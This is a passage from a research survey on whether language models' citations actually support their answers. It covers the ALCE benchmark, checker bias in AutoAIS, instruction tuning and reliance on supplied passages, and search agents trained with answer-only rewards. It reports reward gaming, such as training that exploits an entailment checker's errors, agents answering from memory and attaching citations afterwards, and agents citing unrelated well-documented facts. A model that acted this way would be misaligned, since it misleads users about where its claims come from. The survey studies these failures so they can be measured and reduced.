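Passages that are on topic but make a different point are especially likely to cause such mistakes, and a search returns many of them. Stronger models have the same weakness, at least in law. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), frontier models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to legal authorities that were on topic but made a different point.

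Reranking still improves citations when people or an independent checker do the final scoring. Muller and colleagues reranked the five to ten passages behind each answer with an entailment model and scored the results with human labels. On average across the five languages, the share of answers with a supporting citation rose from 25.8% to 36.8%. A perfect choice among the same passages would have reached 41.3%, so the reranker achieved about 70% of the possible gain.

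### The untested effect of tuning for exact match

Bohnet and colleagues did no special modelling to maximise exact match, such as instruction tuning or chain-of-thought prompting. They add that models tuned for greater exact match "may also achieve higher AIS scores". The study shows that exact match and attribution diverge across system designs, but it does not test the effect of such tuning.

The correlation of 0.45 cannot show whether a model that answers more questions correctly would improve attribution if everything else stayed the same, because the systems also differ in their search methods, citation rules and readers. Changing the citation rule alone moved AIS by 12.3 points without changing exact match.

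The two closest experiments in the study gave different results, and neither tested instruction tuning or chain of thought. Similar exemplars raised exact match by ten points and AIS by a few points at most. With tuned GTR, training the reader on one passage instead of 50 raised exact match by 4.9 points but lowered AIS by 6.8. A direct test would compare the same model before and after instruction tuning, with the same search component and citation rule, and have people rate whether the cited passages support the answers.

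## Prompting and tuning for citations: the ALCE benchmark and its successors

Bohnet and colleagues scored short answers with one citation each, but chatbots usually write several sentences, each of which may need its own source. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores longer answers automatically. It measures correctness and citation quality separately, so researchers can check whether a change in prompt or tuning improves both.

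### What ALCE measures

ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, such as when the US broke away from England, which could mean the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty in 1783. QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears. ELI5 has questions from a Reddit forum that need explanations, such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage. The system retrieves 100-word passages and writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three of them.

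ALCE measures correctness differently on each dataset. For ASQA, it is the share of the reference short answers that appear in the response, so writing in full sentences does not lower the score. For QAMPARI, a program compares the system's list with the reference list and gives full recall for five correct items. For ELI5, InstructGPT turned each reference answer into three claims, and an entailment model checks how many of them follow from the response.

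The same entailment model scores the citations. Let $\phi(C,s)$ be 1 if the passages in $C$ together entail sentence $s$, and 0 if they do not or if $C$ is empty. Citation recall is the average of $\phi(C,s)$ over all sentences. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the others support it without $c$:

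$$\phi(\{c\},s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

Suppose a response has two sentences. One gives the dates of both the declaration and the treaty, and cites a passage on the declaration, a passage on the treaty and a general passage on colonies. The other has no citation. Citation recall is 50%, because the citations support only one of the two sentences. Citation precision is 67%, because that sentence needs two of its three citations, but not the one on colonies.

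If a second passage on the declaration replaces the one on colonies, precision falls to 33%. Neither declaration passage supports the whole sentence by itself, and removing either leaves the support unchanged, so both count as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure wrongly penalises citations that give partial support.

High citation scores are easy to get if correctness doesn't matter. Copying the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage and citing that passage scores 98.7% on both citation measures for ASQA, but only 18.9% on correctness.

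### Prompting strategies for the same model

Gao and colleagues tested several strategies on ChatGPT, using a version of GPT-3.5. In the baseline, the model reads five full passages, an instruction to cite them and two exemplars. The alternatives work as follows:

- **Summaries or snippets:** the model reads shortened versions of ten passages.
- **Search while writing:** the model issues its own queries as it composes the answer.
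- **Closed book:** the model answers from memory, and a search then attaches the best-matching passage to each sentence.
- **Reranking:** the model writes four answers with the baseline prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest automatic citation recall.

The first row shows the baseline's scores, and the other rows show changes in points. Each cell lists correctness, then citation recall. For QAMPARI, correctness is the recall of list items.

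| Strategy | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | Overall pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 40.4 / 73.6 | 20.8 / 20.5 | 12.0 / 51.1 | Baseline |
| Summaries | +2.9 / −4.7 | +2.8 / +3.1 | +0.5 / +0.4 | More correct, citations mixed |
| Snippets | +1.0 / −8.3 | +3.7 / +2.4 | +2.3 / −0.7 | More correct, citations mixed |
| Search while writing | −8.0 / −15.3 | −3.6 / −5.6 | +1.4 / −5.5 | Worse citations, usually less correct |
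| Closed book | −2.1 / −46.9 | +12.1 / −10.5 | +6.6 / −35.6 | Often more correct, much worse citations |
| Reranking | −0.2 / +11.2 | +2.0 / +0.7 | −0.6 / +18.2 | Better citations, similar correctness |

The closed-book results show the sharpest trade-off between correctness and citation quality. Gao and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that irrelevant passages distracted the model. Without passages, it often wrote correct sentences, but the search could not find passages that resembled them.

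Summaries fit more answers into the prompt but lose details needed for citations. When the model could also open the full text of selected passages, citation recall on ASQA returned to 73.4%, almost the baseline level, but correctness fell from 43.3% to 39.1%.

Smaller changes to the prompt can also move correctness and citation recall in opposite directions. With no exemplars, ChatGPT scored 41.9% on correctness and 69.3% on citation recall. Adding one exemplar changed these to 39.8% and 74.6%. An evaluator who gives an exemplar to only one of two systems could therefore create a five-point difference in citation recall.

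### Chain of thought for citations

In *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the ordinary exemplar with one that includes reasoning steps. The model identifies the relevant documents, writes and cites a statement for each, merges statements with the same meaning, and puts the remaining statements in order. A separate step then adds citations to any sentences that have none.

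Their main tables combine the two changes, but an ablation on ASQA separates them. These are the scores without and with chain of thought, both with one exemplar and without the step that adds missing citations:

| Model | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 32.8 → 36.8 | 59.6 → 64.1 | 53.4 → 57.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.8 → 34.9 | 19.9 → 23.3 | 23.4 → 26.4 |
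| LLaMA-2-70B | 38.8 → 42.6 | 63.7 → 69.1 | 58.1 → 67.9 |

All nine scores rose, so a prompt can improve correctness and citations together. But the reasoning steps tell the model how to cite, so a general request to think step by step might help less. Ji and colleagues tried five descriptions of the steps on LLaMA-2-70B and got quite different scores. If they reported results from the best description, the gains are somewhat inflated.

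Their comparison with ChatGPT repeats the mismatch in Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra. Given passages chosen to contain the answers, LLaMA-2-70B reached 73.5% citation recall on ASQA, close to ChatGPT's 74.5%. But only LLaMA used chain of thought and the extra citation step. It scored 67.4% without them, and nobody tested ChatGPT with them.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tested models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found the poorest citations with *Chain-of-Note*, which has the model write notes on each document before answering. Models using Chain-of-Note cited documents that were not valid evidence about five times as often as models tuned on reasoning traces, so writing more before the answer evidently does not guarantee better citations.

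*Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared commercial search models that use the same search system, with and without reasoning. For Perplexity's reasoning model, 18.0% of citations failed to support the answer, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary model. The reasoning model also gave about half as many citations, 8.2 per query compared with 16.0. These figures imply that unsupportive citations fell from about 5.5 to 1.5 per query, while supportive ones fell from about 10.5 to 6.7. Part of the improvement may therefore come from citing more selectively. Reasoning made almost no difference to the study's other two failure rates, and the researchers attribute the choice of sources to the search system.

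### Instruction tuning and citations

The previous experiments change the prompt. ALCE also gives a fairly direct test of instruction tuning, because Alpaca and Vicuna both come from LLaMA. Gao and colleagues ran them on ASQA with three retrieved passages per question:

| Model | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 22.6% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | 32.1% | 12.3% | 14.1% |
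| Vicuna-7B | 34.6% | 40.3% | 42.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 26.9% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.9% | 51.1% | 50.1% |

Tuning improved both correctness and citation recall, but by very different amounts, so a model that became better at answering did not automatically become good at citing. Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B are only 2.5 points apart on correctness but 28 points apart on citation recall. Alpaca's citation recall had a standard deviation of seven points between runs, which is large but not enough to explain the 28-point gap.

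Much of the gain probably comes from learning to follow the citation instruction. Gao and colleagues observed that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but cited the wrong sources or none. Vicuna-13B's citation recall was 51.6% by human ratings and 50.3% by the automatic metric on the same sample, so its improvement is unlikely to be a scoring error.

The later study *Citation Failure* (2025) separates failures to answer from failures to cite. It found a correlation of 0.75 between answer scores and evidence recall, with recall measured only on correctly answered questions. That is a stronger relation than Bohnet and colleagues reported between exact match and AIS. However, the correlation covers different tasks as well as models, so some of it could come from easy tasks that raise both scores.

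### Instruction tuning and reliance on supplied text

Researchers can test whether a model answers from a supplied passage or from memory by giving it a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, ran this test throughout instruction tuning. Their tests included altered biographies of real people, invented accounts of world events, and requests to end famous sayings with the wrong word.

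Before tuning on TULU, a collection of instructions, Llama 2 7B followed the supplied text 30% of the time. The rate rose to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%, while the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. On the invented world events alone, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Goyal and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Mistral and Pythia models and with two other tuning datasets.

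They tested several explanations by changing the tuning data:

- Removing examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals, so memorising those facts during tuning was not the cause.
- Keeping only examples with supplied text did not prevent it either.
- Removing the 25% of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the text almost eliminated it.

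The last result suggests that examples with redundant text cause the fall. Suppose one passage says that an unknown person called Emmy played the violin, and another says that Einstein did. The model needs the passage to answer a question about Emmy, but may be able to answer one about Einstein from memory. Early in training, errors on examples like Emmy's are large and train the model to use the passage. Once it does, examples like Einstein's account for more of the remaining error, which the model can reduce by answering from memory.

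Goyal and colleagues formalise this in a one-layer model. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the answer in the passage and $p_a$ the probability of the remembered answer. The preference for the passage is

$$M=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_a}$$

Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that $M$ rises after one training step and falls after the next. The proof shows that the mechanism can produce the curve, but the filtering experiments are better evidence that it operates in full-sized models.

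Adding contradictory examples to the tuning data helped on similar questions but not on the altered sayings. Adding them to Alpaca's data also cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Prompting the model to prefer the supplied text did not stop the decline.

Longer tuning lost much of the early gain in reliance, but the final 35% was still above the 30% before tuning. Although the experiments measured answers rather than citations, they show why rising benchmark scores cannot establish citation faithfulness. If the passage and the model's memory agree, the answer and citation look the same whichever one the model used.

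*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) gives a different explanation. It finds that models become worse at using supplied text when the chat template marks it as part of the user's turn. Few tuning examples depend on text from the user, so the model may learn to give that text less weight. Marking the examples that do depend on it improved performance on tasks that require using such text.

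It can also be sensible for a model not to follow a passage if the passage is false. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families. The tuned models rejected false statements more often, but only when the statements were brief and unsupported. This weakens the case that tuning makes models rely less on passages in general, although it doesn't easily explain the decline on Goyal and colleagues' full passages about invented events.

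The effect also depends on the tuning data. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models tuned with more text from the target subject did better when the test supplied supporting text, but generally worse when it supplied no text or text that conflicted with the correct answer. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* likewise found that training with supplied text made models depend more on it and less on memory. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), such training made Vicuna-7B more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

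### Tuning aimed at citations

ALCE has no training set, but researchers have built their own data and rewards for citing. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for supportive and relevant citations as well as correct answers. LLaMA-2-7B trained this way outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions from ALCE. In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B to ground its answers in quotations, and reported that this improved citation quality on ALCE by an average of 14.21%.

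Both trained models also outperformed versions of ChatGPT that were only prompted, but as with Llama 3 8B and Claude on SQuAD, this is weak evidence of which underlying model is better.

Tuning on answers alone gives a more complicated result. Gao and colleagues trained a small reader model on more than 4,000 ASQA examples without citations, then used a search to attach a passage to each sentence. The table compares it with prompted ChatGPT on ASQA:

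| System | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned reader, citations added afterwards | 28.4% | 58.1% |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| ChatGPT with five passages | 40.4% | 73.6% |

The tuned reader scored ten points lower than closed-book ChatGPT on correctness, but its citation recall was more than twice as high. It answered after reading passages, so its sentences were probably closer to text that the search could find.

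Citing can also improve when the answers do not change at all. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, gave models a question, its answer and a text, and asked them to select the supporting sentences. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama on about a million synthetic examples and compared it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had only an instruction. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

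| Dataset | 1B before tuning | 1B after tuning | 70B, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 46.7 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| HotpotQA | 8.9 | 78.2 | 52.5 |
| QuAC | 15.4 | 91.1 | 88.7 |
| CoQA | 19.4 | 74.8 | 79.8 |

The 70B model generated the questions and answers in the training data. It scored low on HotpotQA because it found only 37.5% of the supporting sentences, although 87.6% of those it selected were right. HotpotQA questions need facts from several sentences, and the tuned model's training data included similar cases. Adding exemplars to the 70B model's prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two models.

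In *From Evidence to Judgment*, tuning on reasoning traces improved citations less evenly. Models cited more of the available support, but their citation precision fell slightly, from 74–87% to 71–80%. The untuned models' higher precision is less impressive because they cited very few documents.

### Using the citation metric as a reward

Some training methods use the same kind of checker that later scores the system. *Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models* (2024), for example, describes a method that alternates between generating cited answers and training on those that a factual-consistency model accepts. ALCE scores citations with an entailment model that makes a similar check. Training can therefore exploit the checker's mistakes, as reranking with AutoAIS did.

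ALCE's reranking experiment gives a small-scale measure of this problem. Gao and colleagues had people rate answers to 100 questions from each of two datasets, before and after choosing the best of four samples by automatic citation recall:

| Dataset | Automatic citation recall | Human-rated citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 75.3 → 83.9 | 74.7 → 79.3 |
| ELI5 | 52.8 → 63.0 | 50.8 → 59.7 |

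On ASQA, the gain was 4.6 points in human evaluation and 8.6 on the metric. On ELI5, it was 8.9 in human evaluation and 10.2 on the metric. With only 100 questions per dataset, the exact differences are uncertain. Training could exploit the checker's errors more than choosing among four samples does, because training repeatedly changes the model to raise its score.

The metric can still track progress during training, but the final test needs human judges or an independent checker. New questions show whether the skill carries over to other subjects, but they are not enough on their own because the same checker may make the same mistakes on them.

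### ExpertQA: a checker that favours some designs

A checker can also favour a system that was never trained against it. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 484 experts in 32 fields to write questions from their work and judge answers from six systems. The experts rated whether the cited evidence fully supported each claim.

Compared with the experts' ratings, AutoAIS had a precision of 88% and a recall of 38%. Experts usually agreed with the citations it accepted, but it missed most of the support they recognised. The table shows its scores on claims that experts considered worth citing and fully supported, so a perfect checker would give every system 100%.

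| System | AutoAIS |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads Google results, then answers | 77.8% |
| GPT-4 reads passages from Sphere, a web collection, then answers | 68.9% |
| Bing Chat | 32.0% |
| GPT-4 answers, then a program searches Sphere | 28.1% |
| GPT-4 answers, then a program searches Google | 24.1% |
| GPT-4 writes both the answer and web addresses from memory | 15.6% |

AutoAIS recognised support far more often when the model was given the evidence before answering. Such a model tends to repeat its source's wording, while connecting an answer from memory to the evidence may require background knowledge. For example, one claim recommended calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water, and its source recommended alkalis. The expert accepted the citation, presumably knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali, but AutoAIS rejected it. AutoAIS also missed support spread across several sources.

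Experts also found citations more complete when a system read search results before answering than when it searched afterwards. AutoAIS ranked the two approaches in the same order but overestimated the difference. If experts judged half of each system's claims to be supported, then at the acceptance rates in the table, those claims would add 39 points to the AutoAIS score of the system that reads Google results first, but only 12 to the score of the one that searches Google afterwards.

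Further training on ExpertQA raised the checker's recall from 38% to 91%, while its precision fell to 82%. Recall was then 98% for the system that reads Google results and 95% for the one that searches Google after answering, so the training removed most of the checker's bias between these two designs.

This bias matters for ALCE because both studies used the same entailment model. ALCE's closed-book system trailed the baseline by 47 points on citation recall for ASQA, but the human raters checked only systems that had read passages. The entailment model may therefore have missed some valid citations for the closed-book answers. The error was probably smaller on ASQA, because its factual questions are simpler than the experts' questions. Measuring how much of the 47-point gap is real would require human ratings of the closed-book system.

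## Search agents rewarded for correct answers: whether their citations improve

Bohnet and colleagues suggested that tuning a system for higher exact match might also improve its attribution, but did not test this. Search agents, which are language models that write their own search queries while working on a question, come closer to a test. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

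### Training Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters to answer questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt tells the model to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge. When the model writes a query, a program runs the search and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model reasons about them, then searches again or answers. If the question is where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born, the model might search for the architect, read that it was Jørn Utzon, search for Utzon and answer "Copenhagen".

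The reward is the exact match between the final answer and the reference:

$$r(x,y)=\mathrm{EM}(a_{\mathrm{pred}},a_{\mathrm{gold}})$$

An agent that answers "Copenhagen" from memory and ignores the passages earns the same reward as one that finds the answer in them. Unlike the models in the previous section that were trained on citation data, Search-R1 is not rewarded for citing well, and its prompt has no instruction to cite.

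The training adjusts the model using only the words it wrote, not the inserted passages. Without this restriction, the seven-billion-parameter model's average exact match over seven datasets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

An untrained Qwen model that received passages from a single search averaged 30.4%, so Jin and colleagues report a relative improvement of 41%. Part of that gain probably comes from learning to give the short answers that exact match requires. The untrained model averaged 18.1% without search and 10.6% when asked to reason step by step. Wordier answers are a more likely reason for that drop than lost knowledge. A better baseline is a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning on the same questions but unable to search. It averaged 27.6%, so searching added about 15 points.

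The training algorithm also determined which starting model did better. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the base model reached 43.1% and the instruction-tuned model 38.5%. With GRPO, another common algorithm, the base model reached 35.0% and the instruction-tuned model 39.6%.

### Planting words in an uncited passage

Researchers have to change the sources and see how the output changes to find out whether a model relied on the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document and the document both supports and causally affected the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite.

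The test by Wallat and colleagues assumes that a model should not cite irrelevant text. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources, answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages. The researchers then copied short phrases from its answers into other passages and ran the model again. When a copied phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had earlier judged that passage relevant but not cited it, 55% if it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% if the passage was random.

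In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on smaller models and added a control. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then append four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to another of the five passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gives the same answer but now cites the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article is still among the passages.

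The control measures how often the model would cite the altered passage without the planted words. Subtracting this rate leaves the effect of the planting:

$$\mathrm{Attr}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

In the main version of the test, which uses a retrieved but uncited passage, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original text, and greedy decoding then reproduces the original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also tried planting words in a passage from a different question. This required new control runs, in which the models cited the unrelated passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

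The control matters most when the model has already cited the altered passage for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the starting model had cited all 69 such passages before the planting, so the fact that it cited 58 of them (84%) somewhere in its new answer does not by itself show widespread post-rationalization. On the relevant sentence, it cited nine of the 69 passages with the planted words and none without them.

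Wallat and colleagues' 57% therefore probably needs little correction, because that version also only added words to a passage the model had not cited. It is still four times the rate that Khan and Bhuyan found for Qwen on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models, planted phrases and citation rules. Command R+ can attach several sources to one phrase, so it can cite an altered passage alongside the one it originally cited. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original.

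### Three agents and their starting model

Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether training for correct answers reduces post-rationalization. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other teams had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. *ReSearch* (2025) describes training with GRPO, without examples of reasoning to imitate. R-Search's developers also rewarded some steps in its searches.

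All four models received the same five passages for each question and the same prompt. The prompt's instructions were to use only those passages, end every sentence with one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. The questions came from four datasets, about 500 from each. The table shows the share of tested sentences for which the citation moved to the planted passage.

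| Dataset | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the starting model on any dataset. R-Search was worse on all four, but only the three-point difference on RAGTruth was significant (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference remains significant after correcting for all 12 comparisons. However, R-Search was not significantly worse on any dataset when the scoring rule counted a citation anywhere in the answer.

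Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points. On Natural Questions, a seven-point improvement would have halved the starting model's rate, so they could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. The interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse.

They also switched off the agents' own searching. This kept differences in search skill from confounding the comparison, but the results may not apply to passages an agent finds for itself. The change also put the agents in an unfamiliar format, which may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items and 52% of the QAMPARI items, compared with 30% and 37% for the starting model. The rates in the table therefore come from partly different questions, and Search-R1's would look too good if it skipped the questions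 whose answers are hardest to cite.

Outcome rewards probably did not teach it the caution behind its abstentions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent from the same Qwen model with no reward for abstaining. When that agent could search, it declined to answer only 1.2% of questions, although its prompt also allowed it to abstain.

The null result has two further limitations. Khan and Bhuyan had no model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of fine-tuning. They also did not check by hand whether the moved citations were mistakes. Four planted words can sometimes state the answer, and a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the passage that now contains it.

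### A medical agent whose citations got worse

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, directly measured whether ordinary citations support the answer, which the planted-text test does not do, and found that outcome rewards weakened that support. They also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but first fine-tuned it on 38,000 examples of searching and citing, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with two different rewards.

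| Training | Accuracy | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then outcome reward only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewards for answers and citations | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Accuracy is the average over four medical benchmarks. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, assessed the claims in answers to 800 of the benchmark questions. The last column includes claims with no citation, so some of the increase to 31.8% may come from citing less often rather than citing badly.

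Chen and colleagues then replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the agent trained on both answers and citations but by only 5 for the agent trained on answers alone, which evidently relied more on memory.

Several differences between the studies may explain why outcome rewards doubled the problem here when Khan and Bhuyan found almost no change. Chen and colleagues' model had already learned to cite, so its citations had more room to get worse. It also chose its own searches, and exam questions with answer options may be easier to answer from memory. The studies also used different measures, and a model whose citations usually support its claims can still be led by a few planted words to cite the wrong passage.

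The successful reward withholds credit for a correct answer unless the citations also pass. Leaving out two smaller terms that concern searching, it is

$$R=r_{\mathrm{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_{\mathrm{faith}}>0]+\lambda\,r_{\mathrm{faith}}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The citation score $r_{\mathrm{faith}}$ is positive only if every claim cites a passage that an entailment model accepts as support. A single unsupported claim makes it negative and cancels the credit for accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed this condition but kept the separate citation bonus, 12.8% of claims lacked support instead of 4.7%, while accuracy hardly changed. The entailment model used in training was not the final judge, so this gain is less likely to come from exploiting the checker's errors.

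### Reasoning that leaves out the documents

An agent's written reasoning can also fail to reflect what it retrieved. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the reasoning after each search was consistent with the retrieved text and made use of it. On Natural Questions, two versions of Search-R1 had nearly the same exact-match scores (0.480 and 0.488), but the first version's reasoning passed this test in 68.5% of cases and the second's in 24.1%.

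Much of the gap seems to come from the form of the output. The lower-scoring version had an extra reward for following the required format. After reading a passage, it often wrote only what it still had to find, without discussing the passage, and searched again. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. Its last piece of reasoning contained the answer in 3.2% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the other version.

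The retrieved documents almost certainly still contributed to the agent's answers, because the model that Jin and colleagues trained without search scored 0.297 on Natural Questions, 19 points below this agent. An agent can use a passage without mentioning it in its reasoning, and it can discuss one passage at length and then cite another. Faithful reasoning and faithful citation therefore need separate tests, and Xu and colleagues tested only the first.

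They also tried to improve it with a method called VERITAS. It extends Search-R1's recipe with a small reward for reasoning that reflects the retrieved text, weighted 0.05 against 1 for exact match. Because running a large judge throughout training would be expensive, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate Claude's verdicts. The Qwen model agreed with one author's ratings on 91 of 100 examples.

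| Training | Exact match | Reasoning reflects retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Extra reward phased in after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |
| Extra reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |

These are averages over seven datasets. With the reward phased in, exact match rose on all seven, and three training runs averaged 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. The baseline, Search-R1, is a single published model, so it is unclear how much its score would vary between runs.

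The last column is weaker evidence, because Xu and colleagues used the same small judge for training and this evaluation. Training can exploit the judge's mistakes, as reranking with AutoAIS did. A simple text match is a more independent check. The final reasoning contained the answer in 86.9% of cases, up from 80.8%, although this version had no reward for including it.

Faithfulness and accuracy still conflicted somewhat. Applying the extra reward from the start produced the most faithful reasoning but lost most of the gain in accuracy, though the model was no less accurate than Search-R1. Xu and colleagues think that an early faithfulness reward discourages the model from exploring different ways of searching. Raising the reward's weight above 0.05 also lowered performance.

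### Rewarding the evidence behind an answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, January 2026) describes a reward that depends on the citations themselves. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. The agent has to find the film, then the director, then the birthplace. Before training, a language model splits the question into statements to check, such as "this film won the prize" and "this person directed it".

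A statement earns credit under three conditions. The final response must name the people or things involved, the cited web pages must support the statement, and other supported statements must connect it to the answer. The citation score $R_c$ is the share of statements that pass, divided by the best share among the agent's attempts at the same question. The full reward is

$$R=(1-\alpha)R_o+\alpha R_o R_c$$

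where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, so a correct answer with no support earns 0.7 and the best-supported correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations.

They trained agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four benchmarks that require long searches. An LLM judge scored the answers.

| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
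|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| 4B, outcome reward | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| 4B, outcome and citation rewards | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| 30B before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 24.7% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| 30B, outcome reward | 18.9% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| 30B, outcome and citation rewards | 24.8% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% |

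Compared with the outcome reward, the citation reward raised accuracy by an average of 8.0 points for the smaller agent and 6.0 for the larger one in tests that allowed up to 128,000 tokens of context, twice the training limit. At the training limit, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. With outcome rewards, the agents learned to search less and often guessed the answer from part of the question, which hurts accuracy more when there is room for a longer search.

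To compare the evidence behind equally correct answers, Zhang and colleagues took BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had solved. The questions had an average of 10.1 statements each. The agent's citations supported 6.2 of them before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training with the outcome reward, and 6.6 when training also included the citation reward. The agent cited 3.8, 3.5 and 4.3 pages respectively. Each page supported about as many statements as before (roughly 1.5), so the agent with the citation reward supported more of its reasoning mainly by citing more pages.

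The ablations show which parts of the reward mattered. These are the 4B agent's average scores over the four benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 28.7% |
| Outcome and citations | 36.6% |
| Without requiring the response to name the people or things involved | 34.3% |
| Without requiring a connection to the answer | 31.9% |
| Citation reward for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

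Without the connection requirement, the agent learned to find well-documented facts that matched single statements but were unrelated to its answer. Rewarding wrong answers for their citations removed the whole benefit. Early in training, when few attempts are correct, this reward can raise a wrong answer's score above its group's average, so training reinforces the wrong answer.

The size of the benefit also depends on $\alpha$. The 4B agent's average gain over outcome rewards was 8.0 points with $\alpha$ set to 0.3, but only 2.2 at 0.1 and 3.7 at 0.5. If Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 because it did best on these benchmarks, the 8.0 is biased upwards, like the score of a prompt picked from many. But the other two settings also beat outcome rewards on average, and the 30B agent also improved at 0.3, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

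### Citing everything

A reward for supported statements can teach an agent to cite everything it retrieved. In *Chaining the Evidence*, the judge checks each statement against all the cited pages together, so an extra page can only add support. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per response to limit this. A user who gets 20 sources still has to work out which one supports a given claim.

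Extra citations also give the checker more chances to accept one by mistake. Chen and colleagues score each claim by the citation that best supports it, so their reward includes a penalty for each search, which limits how many passages the agent can cite. Removing the penalty raised the share of unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the penalty was not the main reason for the improvement.

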